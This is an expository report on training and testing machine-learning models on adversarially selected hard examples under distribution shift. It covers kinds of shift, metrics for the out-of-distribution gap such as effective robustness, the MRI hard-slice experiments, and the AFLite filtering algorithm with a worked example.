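# Training and testing on adversarially selected hard data under distribution shift

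## Distribution shift, slices and adversarial selection

In machine learning, adversarial selection means choosing real examples because a model does badly on them or because they differ from its training data. Researchers use these examples to test models, choose between them and train them. They do this because models that score well on held-out data from their own dataset usually score lower on data from elsewhere, and the average score gives little indication of this drop.

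### Training, validation and test data

A supervised model learns from examples that pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the animal in the photograph. Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. They fit the model's parameters to the training data. They use the validation data to make choices such as when to stop training or which candidate model to keep. They set the test data aside until the end, then use it to estimate how well the finished model will do on examples that were not used to build it.

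Most developers make this division by shuffling the examples and holding out a fixed fraction. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, this method assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so the test score estimates performance only on more data of the same kind. In *Splytters*, a paper on a software library for splitting data in other ways, Larson and Shah (2026) point out that random splits put near-duplicates on both sides, so a model can score well by interpolating between training examples that closely resemble the test examples.

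Images from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, illustrate the problem. The cameras shoot in bursts, at about one frame a second, so a random split puts the same bobcat in front of the same bush in both the training and the test data. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) instead trained a classifier on images from ten camera locations, then tested it on images from those ten locations on other days and from nine locations that had supplied no training images. The classifier misclassified 19% of the images from the familiar locations and 41% of those from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both, so the change of scene is the more likely cause of the higher error rate.

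Images from the familiar locations are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same source as the training data. Images from the new locations are out-of-distribution (OOD). The OOD gap is how much worse a model performs on OOD data, and its size depends on what that performance is compared with.

### What can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is tested or used on. The joint probability of input x and label y is p(x, y), and researchers usually classify shifts by which part of it changes.

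In a covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the relation between input and label, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when the images are darker but a car should still be labeled as a car.

In label shift, the label frequencies p(y) change but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which many more patients have the disease but its symptoms don't change. A classifier trained before the outbreak, when pneumonia was rarer, will underestimate the chance that a given patient has it.

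Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example that Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drinks.

The same chapter shows why no method can cope with every shift. Suppose the photographs stay the same, but the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" and the correct label for every dog becomes "cat". The change would be impossible to detect from unlabelled photographs. Any claim that a training method helps under distribution shift therefore depends on an assumption about which shifts can happen.

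Sub-population shift matters more for hard examples than these forms do. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the data as a mixture of K groups in which only the proportions change, from Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y) to Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y). A group that was rare in training can then become common in use. If this shift is expected, extra work on the rare groups is an obvious precaution. But if the new data contain a group that was absent from the training data, no selection from the old data can supply it.

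All of this assumes that the training data are known, and for models trained on huge scrapes of the web they often aren't. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, observe that most mainstream vision-language models (systems that take both images and text) come without access to their training data, and that their categories are too open-ended to define OOD as "unseen category". *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes a similar vagueness for language. Lin and colleagues instead define OOD by how models behave. An object in a picture counts as OOD when a model that matches images to text fails to match it, and as a hard case when several such models fail on it. They add statistical checks, including one that the selected data overlap very little with the training data of open-source models. Even so, this definition begins to blur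 the difference between unfamiliar and difficult data.

### Shortcuts and slices

Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier can label most photographs of cows correctly by detecting grass. It will then fail on a cow that stands somewhere else. Beery and colleagues show this with the online recognition service ClarifAI. Its top label for a cow in a pasture was "cow", with confidence 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Grass is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

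In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset, Waterbirds, that can be used to measure the effect. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while in the validation and test data each kind of bird is evenly divided between the two backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, minimising the average loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their shares of the training data. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%.

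Each of those four combinations is a slice, a subset of a dataset defined by a property, a group label, a cluster or a model's errors. Waterbirds was designed with its slices, but when nobody has labelled the groups, researchers have to search for them. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target of this search as a subset whose average loss exceeds the average over all the data by more than a set threshold, and whose members are coherent enough for a person to interpret. Without the coherence requirement, the task would be trivial, because a list of the model's mistakes would meet the threshold even though it might contain little more than mislabelled and unreadable images.

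Larger and newer models still have the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 publicly available models, partly on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead. Three models that scored within two percentage points of one another on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, differed by more than 55 points on their worst UrbanCars group. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), such models also sometimes report an object that isn't in a picture because the background usually goes with that object.

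### Selecting examples and altering them

The better-known use of "adversarial" in machine learning is in adversarial perturbation, where someone changes an input very slightly, by a few pixel values or characters, in close to the most damaging way possible, until the model gets it wrong. This report is about adversarial selection, which means choosing among examples without changing them.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs that users had tagged on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, removed those that versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, is the filter model here, the model whose errors or predictions decide which examples are selected. *Natural Adversarial Examples* reports that DenseNet-121, a classifier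 that was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of the 7,500 selected images correctly. Ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on usual images of the same 200 classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%.

Perturbed and selected examples also affect models differently. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which most perturbations crafted against one model fooled only models of the same family, whereas their ImageNet-A photographs caused errors in every family they tried. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand perturbations, lowered accuracy on these photographs.

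*Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) describes selection in a general form. A yes-or-no rule φ classifies each example as unusual or not, based on some extra information C about it. The test set keeps only examples with φ = 1, and the training set can optionally be restricted to examples with φ = 0. For Waterbirds, φ = 1 when background and bird disagree. For ImageNet-A, φ depends on the probability that the filter models give to the correct label, with a cut-off at 15%. For a collection of wildlife images, φ = 1 when the image comes from a camera that supplied no training data.

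Which examples count as hard depends a good deal on the rule used to select them. Madras and Zemel applied two reasonable rules to the same everyday photographs to find hard pictures of aeroplanes. One rule, based on which objects usually appear together, selected a picture of the inside of a cabin because no sky was visible. The other, based on the general content of the scene as estimated from captions, selected a picture of an aeroplane under open sky in an odd setting.

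Examples chosen to be unlike the training data are not necessarily hard either. Larson and Shah split a set of sentences labelled for sentiment so that a classifier could tell the training sentences from the test sentences almost without error, but the sentiment model's accuracy did not drop. The two parts differed in length, and the model handled short and long sentences about equally well.

### Where a hard slice can be used

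Testing on a hard slice measures how well a finished model does where a particular difficulty is concentrated. The 60.0% on Waterbirds is one such result. It reveals a weakness but not how often users will run into it, which depends on how common such cases are in use.

Validation data are used to choose which model to keep. Beery and colleagues saved two models from every experiment, one that performed best on validation images from familiar locations and one that performed best on images from a new location, because they did not expect the same model to be best on both. Validation data are also better than training data for finding unknown slices, because a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and its training errors then carry little information. For example, the Waterbirds network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

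Adding the slice to the training data, or giving it more weight there, changes the model but does not necessarily improve it. Sagawa and colleagues minimised the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Combined with strong limits on how closely the network could fit its training data, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

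That is a large gain, but the test used the same groups as training. It is unclear whether training on hard slices also helps under shifts that the slices weren't selected for, or only on more data of the same kind. For example, a network that has learned to recognise waterbirds on land may not do better on birds photographed at night or with another camera.

Extra waterbirds on land may force a network to rely on the bird, in which case what it learns should carry over to other settings. But they may also remove one shortcut and leave the network to use another. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, in images where stars always appeared in one of two corners and moons in one of the other two. The network learned the location. Hard examples with the shapes moved around would make that rule useless. But the moons were also smaller than the stars, so counting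 white pixels would still work until the sizes changed. Only a rule based on shape would work after both changes, and nothing in the training data singles it out.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can prove what worst-case training achieves, but only for a stated set of possible shifts. For group DRO, that set is every mixture of the known groups. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep-learning theory, accordingly describes the purpose of OOD theory as making such assumptions explicit, and offers no guarantee of extrapolation without them.

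Re-splitting an existing dataset takes little effort and shows how much a score depends on the split. Findings differ on whether harder splits give more accurate estimates of performance on new data. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared several kinds of split on seven language tasks with newly drawn samples from similar sources. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples. Splits that made training and test data more different were generally more accurate, but still overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), which studied dividing words into their meaningful parts, found random splits more reliable, except when the new test samples were themselves adversarially chosen. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*,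 a review of 257 papers, conclude that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Re-splitting usually keeps the hard examples out of the training data, so it measures a gap in performance but doesn't test whether training on such examples would reduce it.

Randomised collection tests whether writing examples adversarially causes a difference in the trained models. Researchers randomly assign writers to produce either ordinary examples or examples that a given model gets wrong, then train the same kind of model on each set. Because the assignment is random, differences between the writers cannot systematically explain a difference between the models.

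Controlled training experiments apply the same logic to existing data. They keep the model and the number of examples fixed and vary only the selection, so they need a random subset as large as the hard slice as a control. Without it, an apparent benefit or harm of hard examples may come from the amount of data. The result holds for the models and datasets in the experiment, and its relevance to the central question depends on whether the test data include a shift that was not used to select the training examples.

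Comparisons of many existing models are much broader, but they make causes hard to separate because the models differ in size, training data and design all at once. Across the 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues studied, larger models tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.68), but size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). They then compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did worse on UrbanCars by 4.2 points on average, though it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13.

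## How to calculate an out-of-distribution gap

If a classifier gets 90% of its ID test examples right and 76% of its OOD test examples right, its accuracy has dropped by 14 percentage points, or about 16%, and its OOD error rate is 2.4 times its ID error rate. These three measures can rank the same models differently, and researchers have not settled on one. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists the lack of unified metrics as one of the obstacles to research on language models.

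### Measures that need only the model's own scores

Let acc1(f) be the accuracy of a model f on the ID test set and acc2(f) its accuracy on the OOD test set. The simplest measure of the gap is the difference, acc1(f) − acc2(f). Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare two imaginary models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Model A falls from 80% to 75%, a difference of 5 points, and model B falls from 90% to 76%, a difference of 14. The researchers would call A more robust, although B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

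The difference does not measure how accurate the model is on the in-distribution test set. For example, a classifier that guesses at random on both test sets has a difference of about zero.

The relative drop, (acc1 − acc2) / acc1, is the share of its accuracy that a model loses. It is 6.3% for A and 15.6% for B. For very accurate models, it can make a serious change look trivial. A fall from 99% to 98% is a relative drop of about 1%, but the error rate doubles.

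The ratio of error rates, (1 − acc2) / (1 − acc1), reflects that doubling. It is 25/20 = 1.25 for A and 24/10 = 2.4 for B. It has the opposite weakness of making large losses by poor models look small. A fall from 90% to 85% and a fall from 50% to 25% both give a ratio of 1.5, though the second model has lost half of its correct answers. The ratio is also unstable when a model makes almost no ID errors, since a handful of test images can double it.

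Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of a set of named groups, min over g of acc(f, g). We can't calculate it for A or B from their averages alone. If the OOD test set consisted of two equally large groups, A's 75% could come from 75% on both, or from 95% on one and 55% on the other. The measure is useful because an average can hide poor accuracy on one group. The Waterbirds network, for example, averaged 97.3% but scored 60.0% on its worst group. However, a network that scored 60.0% on all four groups would have the same worst-group accuracy. The result also depends on which groups the researchers define, and in a group of 50 test images, each image changes the group's accuracy by two percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is itself a score, and the gap is the difference between it and another score, usually the average.

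### Effective and relative robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so a high acc2 may show only that a model is good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what one would expect from its ID accuracy. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc2(f) − β(acc1(f)),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy of an ordinary model whose ID accuracy is x.

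To find β, they took 78 image classifiers that had trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, with no special method for robustness. They measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet and on a shifted test set, transformed both accuracies with the logit function, and fitted a straight line through the resulting points. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the result as

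β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), expit is its inverse, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line.

The fraction x / (1 − x) is the odds of a correct answer. At 80% accuracy, a model gets four examples right for every one it gets wrong, and at 90% it gets nine right. The logit is the logarithm of these odds. On this scale, going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is a change more than seventeen times as large as going from 50% to 51%. The transformation also keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, unlike a straight line fitted to raw accuracies. Taori and colleagues say they used it because it produced the best linear fits.

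No β is given for models A and B, so this example assumes w = 1 and b = −ln 2, which halves the odds of a correct answer. An ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy then goes from odds of 4 to odds of 2, or 66.7% accuracy, and one with 90% goes from 9 to 4.5, or 81.8%. Model A's effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points, and model B's is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points. The assumed line is close to a real one. It maps an ID accuracy of 88.3% to 79.1%, while the figures that Taori and colleagues report for ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, imply about 79.7%.

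Effective robustness is only as reliable as the fit of the line. The r² was 1.00 after rounding on ImageNetV2 but 0.83 on one set of video frames, where small values of ρ may be little more than scatter. On ImageNet-A the line bends at the accuracy of the filter model, so Taori and colleagues fitted the two sides separately.

A high ρ does not make a model useful, either. A training method could lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness,

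τ(f′) = acc2(f′) − acc2(f),

where f′ is the model that results from applying the method to f. Since A and B are unrelated models, τ does not apply to them. If someone had made B out of A, τ would be +1 point.

Now suppose that someone applies a new training method to model B, and that it goes from 90% and 76% to 80% and 74%.

| Measure | Formula | A (80% → 75%) | B (90% → 76%) | B after the method (80% → 74%) |
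|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | acc1 − acc2 | 5 points | 14 points | 6 points |
| Relative drop | (acc1 − acc2) / acc1 | 6.3% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − acc2) / (1 − acc1) | 1.25 | 2.40 | 1.30 |
| Worst-group accuracy | min over g of acc(f, g) | needs scores by group | needs scores by group | needs scores by group |
| Effective robustness, with the invented β | acc2 − β(acc1) | +8.3 points | −5.8 points | +7.3 points |
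| Relative robustness | acc2(f′) − acc2(f) | does not apply | does not apply | −2 points |

The method cut the difference from 14 points to 6, halved the relative drop, brought the ratio of error rates close to 1 and raised effective robustness by 13 points, but it also made the model worse on both test sets. Of the measures that can be calculated from two average accuracies, only relative robustness is negative.

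Something like this happened when Taori and colleagues tested ResNet-50 classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations. The test used short runs of video frames and counted the worst prediction in each run. These models were on average 4.3 points above the line, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on the test than the ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful method should have both a positive ρ and a positive τ. A positive τ alone is weak evidence of robustness, because anything that makes a model more accurate in general tends to produce one.

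### What to compare the OOD score with

Except for relative robustness, these measures compare a model's score on the out-of-distribution test set with its score on the in-distribution test set, or with a prediction based on that in-distribution score. But the out-of-distribution test set may simply be harder. If photographs from a new camera are so dark that no classifier could identify half of the animals, a model will score lower on them however closely its training data matches them.

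One can instead compare two models on the same test set. Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022) do this for medical images in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*. Let P be the distribution of the original training data, Q the target distribution, and s(P→Q) the score of a model trained on P and tested on Q. They define the gap as s(Q→Q) − s(P→Q), which is how much better the same network does on Q when it is trained on Q instead of P.

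This gap is one part of the drop that a same-model comparison would find:

s(P→P) − s(P→Q) = [s(P→P) − s(Q→Q)] + [s(Q→Q) − s(P→Q)].

The left side is the drop in accuracy. The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two distributions, measured with networks trained on the same distribution they are tested on. The second is the part of the drop that training on target data could recover. Suppose the same kind of network as model A, trained on target data, reached 77% on the target. Then 3 of the 5 points A lost would come from harder test data, and training A on target data could be expected to recover about 2.

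*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, camera traps and countries. It distinguishes four comparisons, which differ in the score compared with the OOD score.

- Train-to-train uses the same model's score on held-out data from the training distribution. It needs no extra training, but it mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty.
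- Test-to-test uses a model that has trained on the target distribution, tested on that distribution. It holds the difficulty of the test constant. The trouble is that it needs enough labelled target data to train a good model, and with too little the reference model will be weak and the gap will look too small.
- Mixed-to-test uses a model that has trained on a mixture of source and target data, again tested on the target. It is a compromise for cases where target data are scarce.
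- Average uses the same model's average score, and compares it with its score on the worst group.

The right comparison depends on the kind of shift. In one WILDS dataset, a model looks for tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and the aim is high average accuracy on those slides. Accuracy might drop because the hospital stains its slides differently, which a model can learn to handle, or because its slides are harder to read. A test-to-test comparison can separate these two causes, but a train-to-train comparison cannot. In another dataset, a model detects toxic comments about eight demographic identities, all of which appear in the training data, but in unequal numbers. The aim is high accuracy for every group, so it makes sense to compare the average with the worst group. A dataset of satellite images combines the two problems, because the model has to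 work on images from later years and do well in every region.

*WILDS* also left out datasets whose shifts did not cause an appreciable drop in performance. That is sensible for a benchmark of methods, but it means the collection cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts harm performance.

### A drop without a gap: hard MRI scans

The two kinds of comparison can give very different results in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies, where low frequencies carry the broad shapes and high frequencies carry the fine detail, and a computer turns these measurements into the image. To save time, the scanner can skip many of the measurements, and software then compensates for the missing ones. Researchers score the result by its structural similarity (SSIM) to the image from a complete scan, with 1 for a perfect match.

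Zalbagi Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, built a hard test set from fastMRI, a public collection of complete scans. They took five slices from the middle of each of 199 knee scans, 995 images in total, and reconstructed them with a network called i-RIM, simulating a scan four times faster than normal. They kept the 100 images with the lowest scores. They left i-RIM, the filter model, out of the later comparison to find out whether images that are hard for one method are hard for others.

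Four reconstruction methods scored lower on the hard images than on ordinary ones, and by similar amounts: two trained networks (U-Net and VarNet), an untrained network that fits itself to each scan separately, and a classical method that looks for an image with a simple mathematical description. The classical method depends on data only through settings such as the weight it gives to simplicity, so a mismatch with its training data is unlikely to explain its drop. A better explanation is that the hard images contain more fine detail, and fast scans skip many of the high frequencies that carry it. In a few cases the image from the complete scan was itself noisy, so even a good reconstruction would have scored badly.

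This suggests that training on hard images would not help much. To test that in their 2022 study, Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues trained one U-Net on target data and another on the original data, then tested both on the target data. They did this for the hard images and for four natural shifts: from knees to brains, from fastMRI knees to knees scanned at Stanford, from one image contrast to another, and from fourfold to twofold acceleration.

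| Target data | SSIM, trained on the target | SSIM, trained on the original data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains instead of knees | 0.9187 | 0.8521 | 0.0666 |
| Stanford knees instead of fastMRI knees | 0.7164 | 0.6830 | 0.0334 |
| Different image contrast | 0.9026 | 0.8506 | 0.0520 |
| Twofold instead of fourfold acceleration | 0.9004 | 0.8385 | 0.0619 |
| Hard fastMRI images | 0.6865 | 0.6861 | 0.0004 |

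The gap on the hard images is about one eightieth of the smallest natural gap. U-Net scores about 0.69 on the hard images whichever of the two datasets it trains on. Better-matched training data will therefore not help U-Net on these images, though a different network might do better.

The reverse can also happen. In the 2021 study, even models trained only on knees scored higher on brains than on knees, because brains are easier to reconstruct. This shift still has the largest gap in the table, and a U-Net trained on brains would have done much better. Comparing a knee model's scores on knees and brains would wrongly suggest that the change of anatomy did no harm.

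Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues also trained U-Nets on mixtures of original and target data in different proportions. For the four natural shifts, the score on the target rose as the share of target data grew, while the score on the original distribution hardly changed until that share became very large. With a suitable mixture, one network did roughly as well on each distribution as a network trained only on that distribution. So U-Net could handle both kinds of image but had lacked training examples from the target distribution.

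The MRI result is a warning for anyone who plans to train on hard examples, but it comes from one network and from a task in which the missing information was never measured. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a photograph of a waterbird on land contains everything needed to recognise the bird, and group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group. A model can score low on a hard slice whether or not the inputs contain the information it needs. To find out which is the case, researchers have to train a model on part of the slice and test it on the rest.

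Even with a target-trained model as the reference, the gap depends on how that model is evaluated. The 2022 study mainly presents a way to close the gap without training on target data. The network adjusts its parameters to each new scan until its output agrees with the measurements the scanner took. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues report that this closes between 87% and 99% of the gap for the four natural shifts. The lowest figure is for the Stanford knees, where VarNet's gap shrinks from 0.0380 to 0.0048. But the second gap is measured against a Stanford-trained VarNet that had gone through the same procedure, which lowered its score from 0.7442 to 0.7295. If the higher score remains the reference, the method closes about 49% of the gap, not 87%. The fastMRI-trained model did improve, from 0.7062 to 0.7247, but much of the reported reduction comes from the drop in the reference score.

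### Models with different training data

Effective robustness also has a reference problem, which became apparent with CLIP and similar models. These models train on images and captions from the web, and they classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, note that most ImageNet models lose 12 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose only 6. On this and several other shifted test sets, CLIP models are far above the line that ordinary ImageNet models follow. When Fang and colleagues trained models on the same images, once with captions and once with class labels, the captions did not make the models more robust. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more diverse training images.

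Shi and colleagues object to this measurement because ImageNet is in-distribution for a model trained on it, but not for a model trained on web captions. The caption model is therefore likely to have a lower acc1 than its general ability would suggest. This lowers β(acc1), and the model looks robust because the line predicts too low an out-of-distribution accuracy for it.

For example, suppose an ImageNet model scores 82% on ImageNet and 75% on a test set drawn from captioned web images, while a caption model scores 75% on ImageNet and 82% on the web images. Both score 70% on a third, shifted test set. Under the line that halves the odds, with ImageNet as the ID test set, the caption model has an effective robustness of +10 points and the ImageNet model +0.5. With the web images as the ID test set, the ImageNet model has +10 and the caption model +0.5, although the models are equally good.

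Shi and colleagues found the same reversal with real models. They trained CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, and made a second ID test set from it by matching captions to ImageNet class names. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models when ImageNet was the ID test set, but mostly below them when the YFCC test set was used instead.

Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once:

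β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b),

where x is the accuracy on one ID test set and y the accuracy on the other. Instead of a line, this fits a plane. To fit it, they used models that had trained on either dataset and on mixtures of the two. Averaged over four shifted test sets, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images, it fell from 5.96 to 0.00. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, the single line had explained little of the variation among the LAION and ImageNet models (r² = 0.22), and the plane explained nearly all of it (0.98).

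We should expect some of this improvement, because the plane has an extra parameter and Shi and colleagues fitted it to the same models they evaluated. Models not used in the fit are a better test. For CLIP models trained on LAION by other researchers, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. For LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet with a method designed to preserve robustness, the average fell only from 8.3 to 4.7. The correction removes most of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models, but some of the remainder may be real.

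The two studies are compatible, since both attribute CLIP's advantage to its training data. CLIP models are more accurate on many shifted test sets, which is what a user cares about. Shi and colleagues show that this accuracy is roughly what one would predict from the models' accuracy on both kinds of ordinary image, so it is not evidence that the training method makes models more robust to shift.

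The correction requires knowing what each model trained on, which rules out many commercial models. It also assumes that the ID test sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted ones. When researchers add hard examples from a new source to the training data, accuracy on the old test set no longer represents everything the model has trained on, so a single line can overstate the new model's robustness, as it can with CLIP.

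### Dividing a drop by its cause

A model's performance can drop because the inputs changed or because the relation between inputs and labels did, and a single number for the drop does not show which. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop into parts. In its example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts whether a person has a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

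Let P be the training distribution and Q the target. R_P(x) is the model's average loss on people with characteristics x if the labels follow P, and R_Q(x) is the same if they follow Q. A comparison of R_P with R_Q makes sense only for people who occur in both states, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S that is concentrated on such people. Its density is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is small wherever either p or q is small. The increase in loss from P to Q is then the sum of

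- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the change from the training inputs to the shared inputs,
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the change in the relation between input and label on the shared inputs, and
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the change from the shared inputs to the target inputs.

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the three parts always add up to the whole.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of West Virginians belong to a type found only there, half of Marylanders belong to a type found only in Maryland, and everyone else belongs to a type common to both states. The model's error rate is 26% for the West Virginia-only type and 41% for the Maryland-only type. For the common type, it is 34% in West Virginia and 37% in Maryland. The overall error rates are then 30% and 39%, as in the real example. Of the 9 points of extra error, 4 arise because the common type is harder to predict than the average West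 Virginian (34 − 30), 3 because the same type of person has different job prospects in Maryland (37 − 34), and 2 because of the Maryland-only type, which the model never trained on (39 − 37).

Cai and colleagues estimate S by training a second classifier to predict which state a person comes from, because real data do not come in three types. People get a high weight if the classifier cannot confidently predict their state. The method needs labelled data from the target, but only enough to evaluate a model, not to train one.

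The remedy depends on what causes the drop. If most of it comes from familiar but harder inputs, developers can give such examples more weight in the existing training data, as training on hard slices does. If the relation between input and label has changed, reweighting old examples will not teach the model the new relation, so developers need new labels or extra information about each person. If the drop comes from unfamiliar inputs, they need to collect examples of those.

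Cai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a change in inputs into "harder" and "unfamiliar" parts is partly arbitrary, because the division depends on how S is defined. But in their experiments, other reasonable definitions led to similar conclusions.

It also doesn't show how much of each part training can remove. The hard MRI images all come from the original collection and are hard mostly because of their fine detail, so nearly all of the drop on them would probably count as a shift towards familiar but harder inputs. Reweighting is the obvious remedy for that part, but a U-Net trained on such images gained only 0.0004.

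## Finding hard examples in existing data

Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues used one network's errors to choose their hard MRI scans, the simplest way to select hard examples. Other methods combine the predictions of many models, follow one model through its training, or group its errors by content.

### Keeping what one model gets wrong

The simplest method is to run a trained model on labelled examples it did not train on, rank them by loss and keep those with the highest loss. This takes one prediction per example. To select from the training data itself, one has to split it, train on one part and select from the other.

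A very high loss is often a sign of a wrong label. When d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, ran a sentiment classifier on 20,000 Amazon reviews, almost all the reviews with the highest loss were mislabelled. One called a CD a waste of money but had a high star rating. On ImageNet, the high-loss images included one of a squirrel holding a piece of pizza, labelled "pizza".

A single model's errors are also partly due to chance. A second model trained on a different sample of the same data would correctly classify some of the examples the first got wrong, which is a reason to combine many models.

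### AFLite

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) trains many small classifiers and removes the examples they usually classify correctly. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to filter a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) later derived the objective it approximates.

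Suppose every example in a dataset D has a fixed list of numbers that describes its input, called its features. Take a subset S of the data, hold out a random part T, train a simple classifier on the features of the rest, and measure its accuracy on T. Le Bras and colleagues call the average of this accuracy over random choices of T the representation bias of S:

R(S) = E_T [accuracy on T of a classifier trained on S without T].

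The objective is to find the subset S of at least n examples with the lowest R(S). The assumption is that a simple classifier is probably using a shortcut if it can predict the labels from the features, but some examples are simply easy.

Nobody can search all the subsets, because their number doubles with every example in the dataset. But R(S) can also be written as an average over examples:

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ p(i),

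where the predictability score p(i) is the probability that a classifier predicts example i correctly when i was not in its training data. Removing the examples with the highest scores should therefore lower R(S). The result is not necessarily the best possible subset, because each removal changes the scores of the examples that remain.

AFLite works as follows.

1. Train a large model on a small part of the data, use it to compute features for all the other examples, and discard that small part.
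2. Split the remaining examples at random into t training examples and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the training examples and record its predictions for the held-out ones.
3. Do this for m random splits.
4. For each example, estimate p(i) as the share of its recorded predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, but only those that score at least τ.
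6. Return to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach τ, or when the dataset is down to its target size n.

A small example run uses ten photographs, five labelled "cow" and five labelled "camel", and the only feature is the background. The eight typical photographs show four cows on grass and four camels on sand. The two exceptions are a cow on sand and a camel on grass. The classifier adopts either the rule "grass means cow and sand means camel" or the reverse, whichever fits more of its training photographs. The settings are t = 3, k = 2, τ = 0.75 and n = 4, with enough random splits that the scores equal the exact probabilities.

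When a typical photograph is held out, the three training photographs come from the other nine, which are seven typical ones and two exceptions. The classifier learns the reverse rule only if both exceptions are among the three, which happens in 7 of the 84 possible draws, so the typical photograph scores 77/84, or 0.92. When an exception is held out, the training data can include only one other exception, so the classifier always learns the usual rule and gets the held-out photograph wrong, giving it a score of 0.

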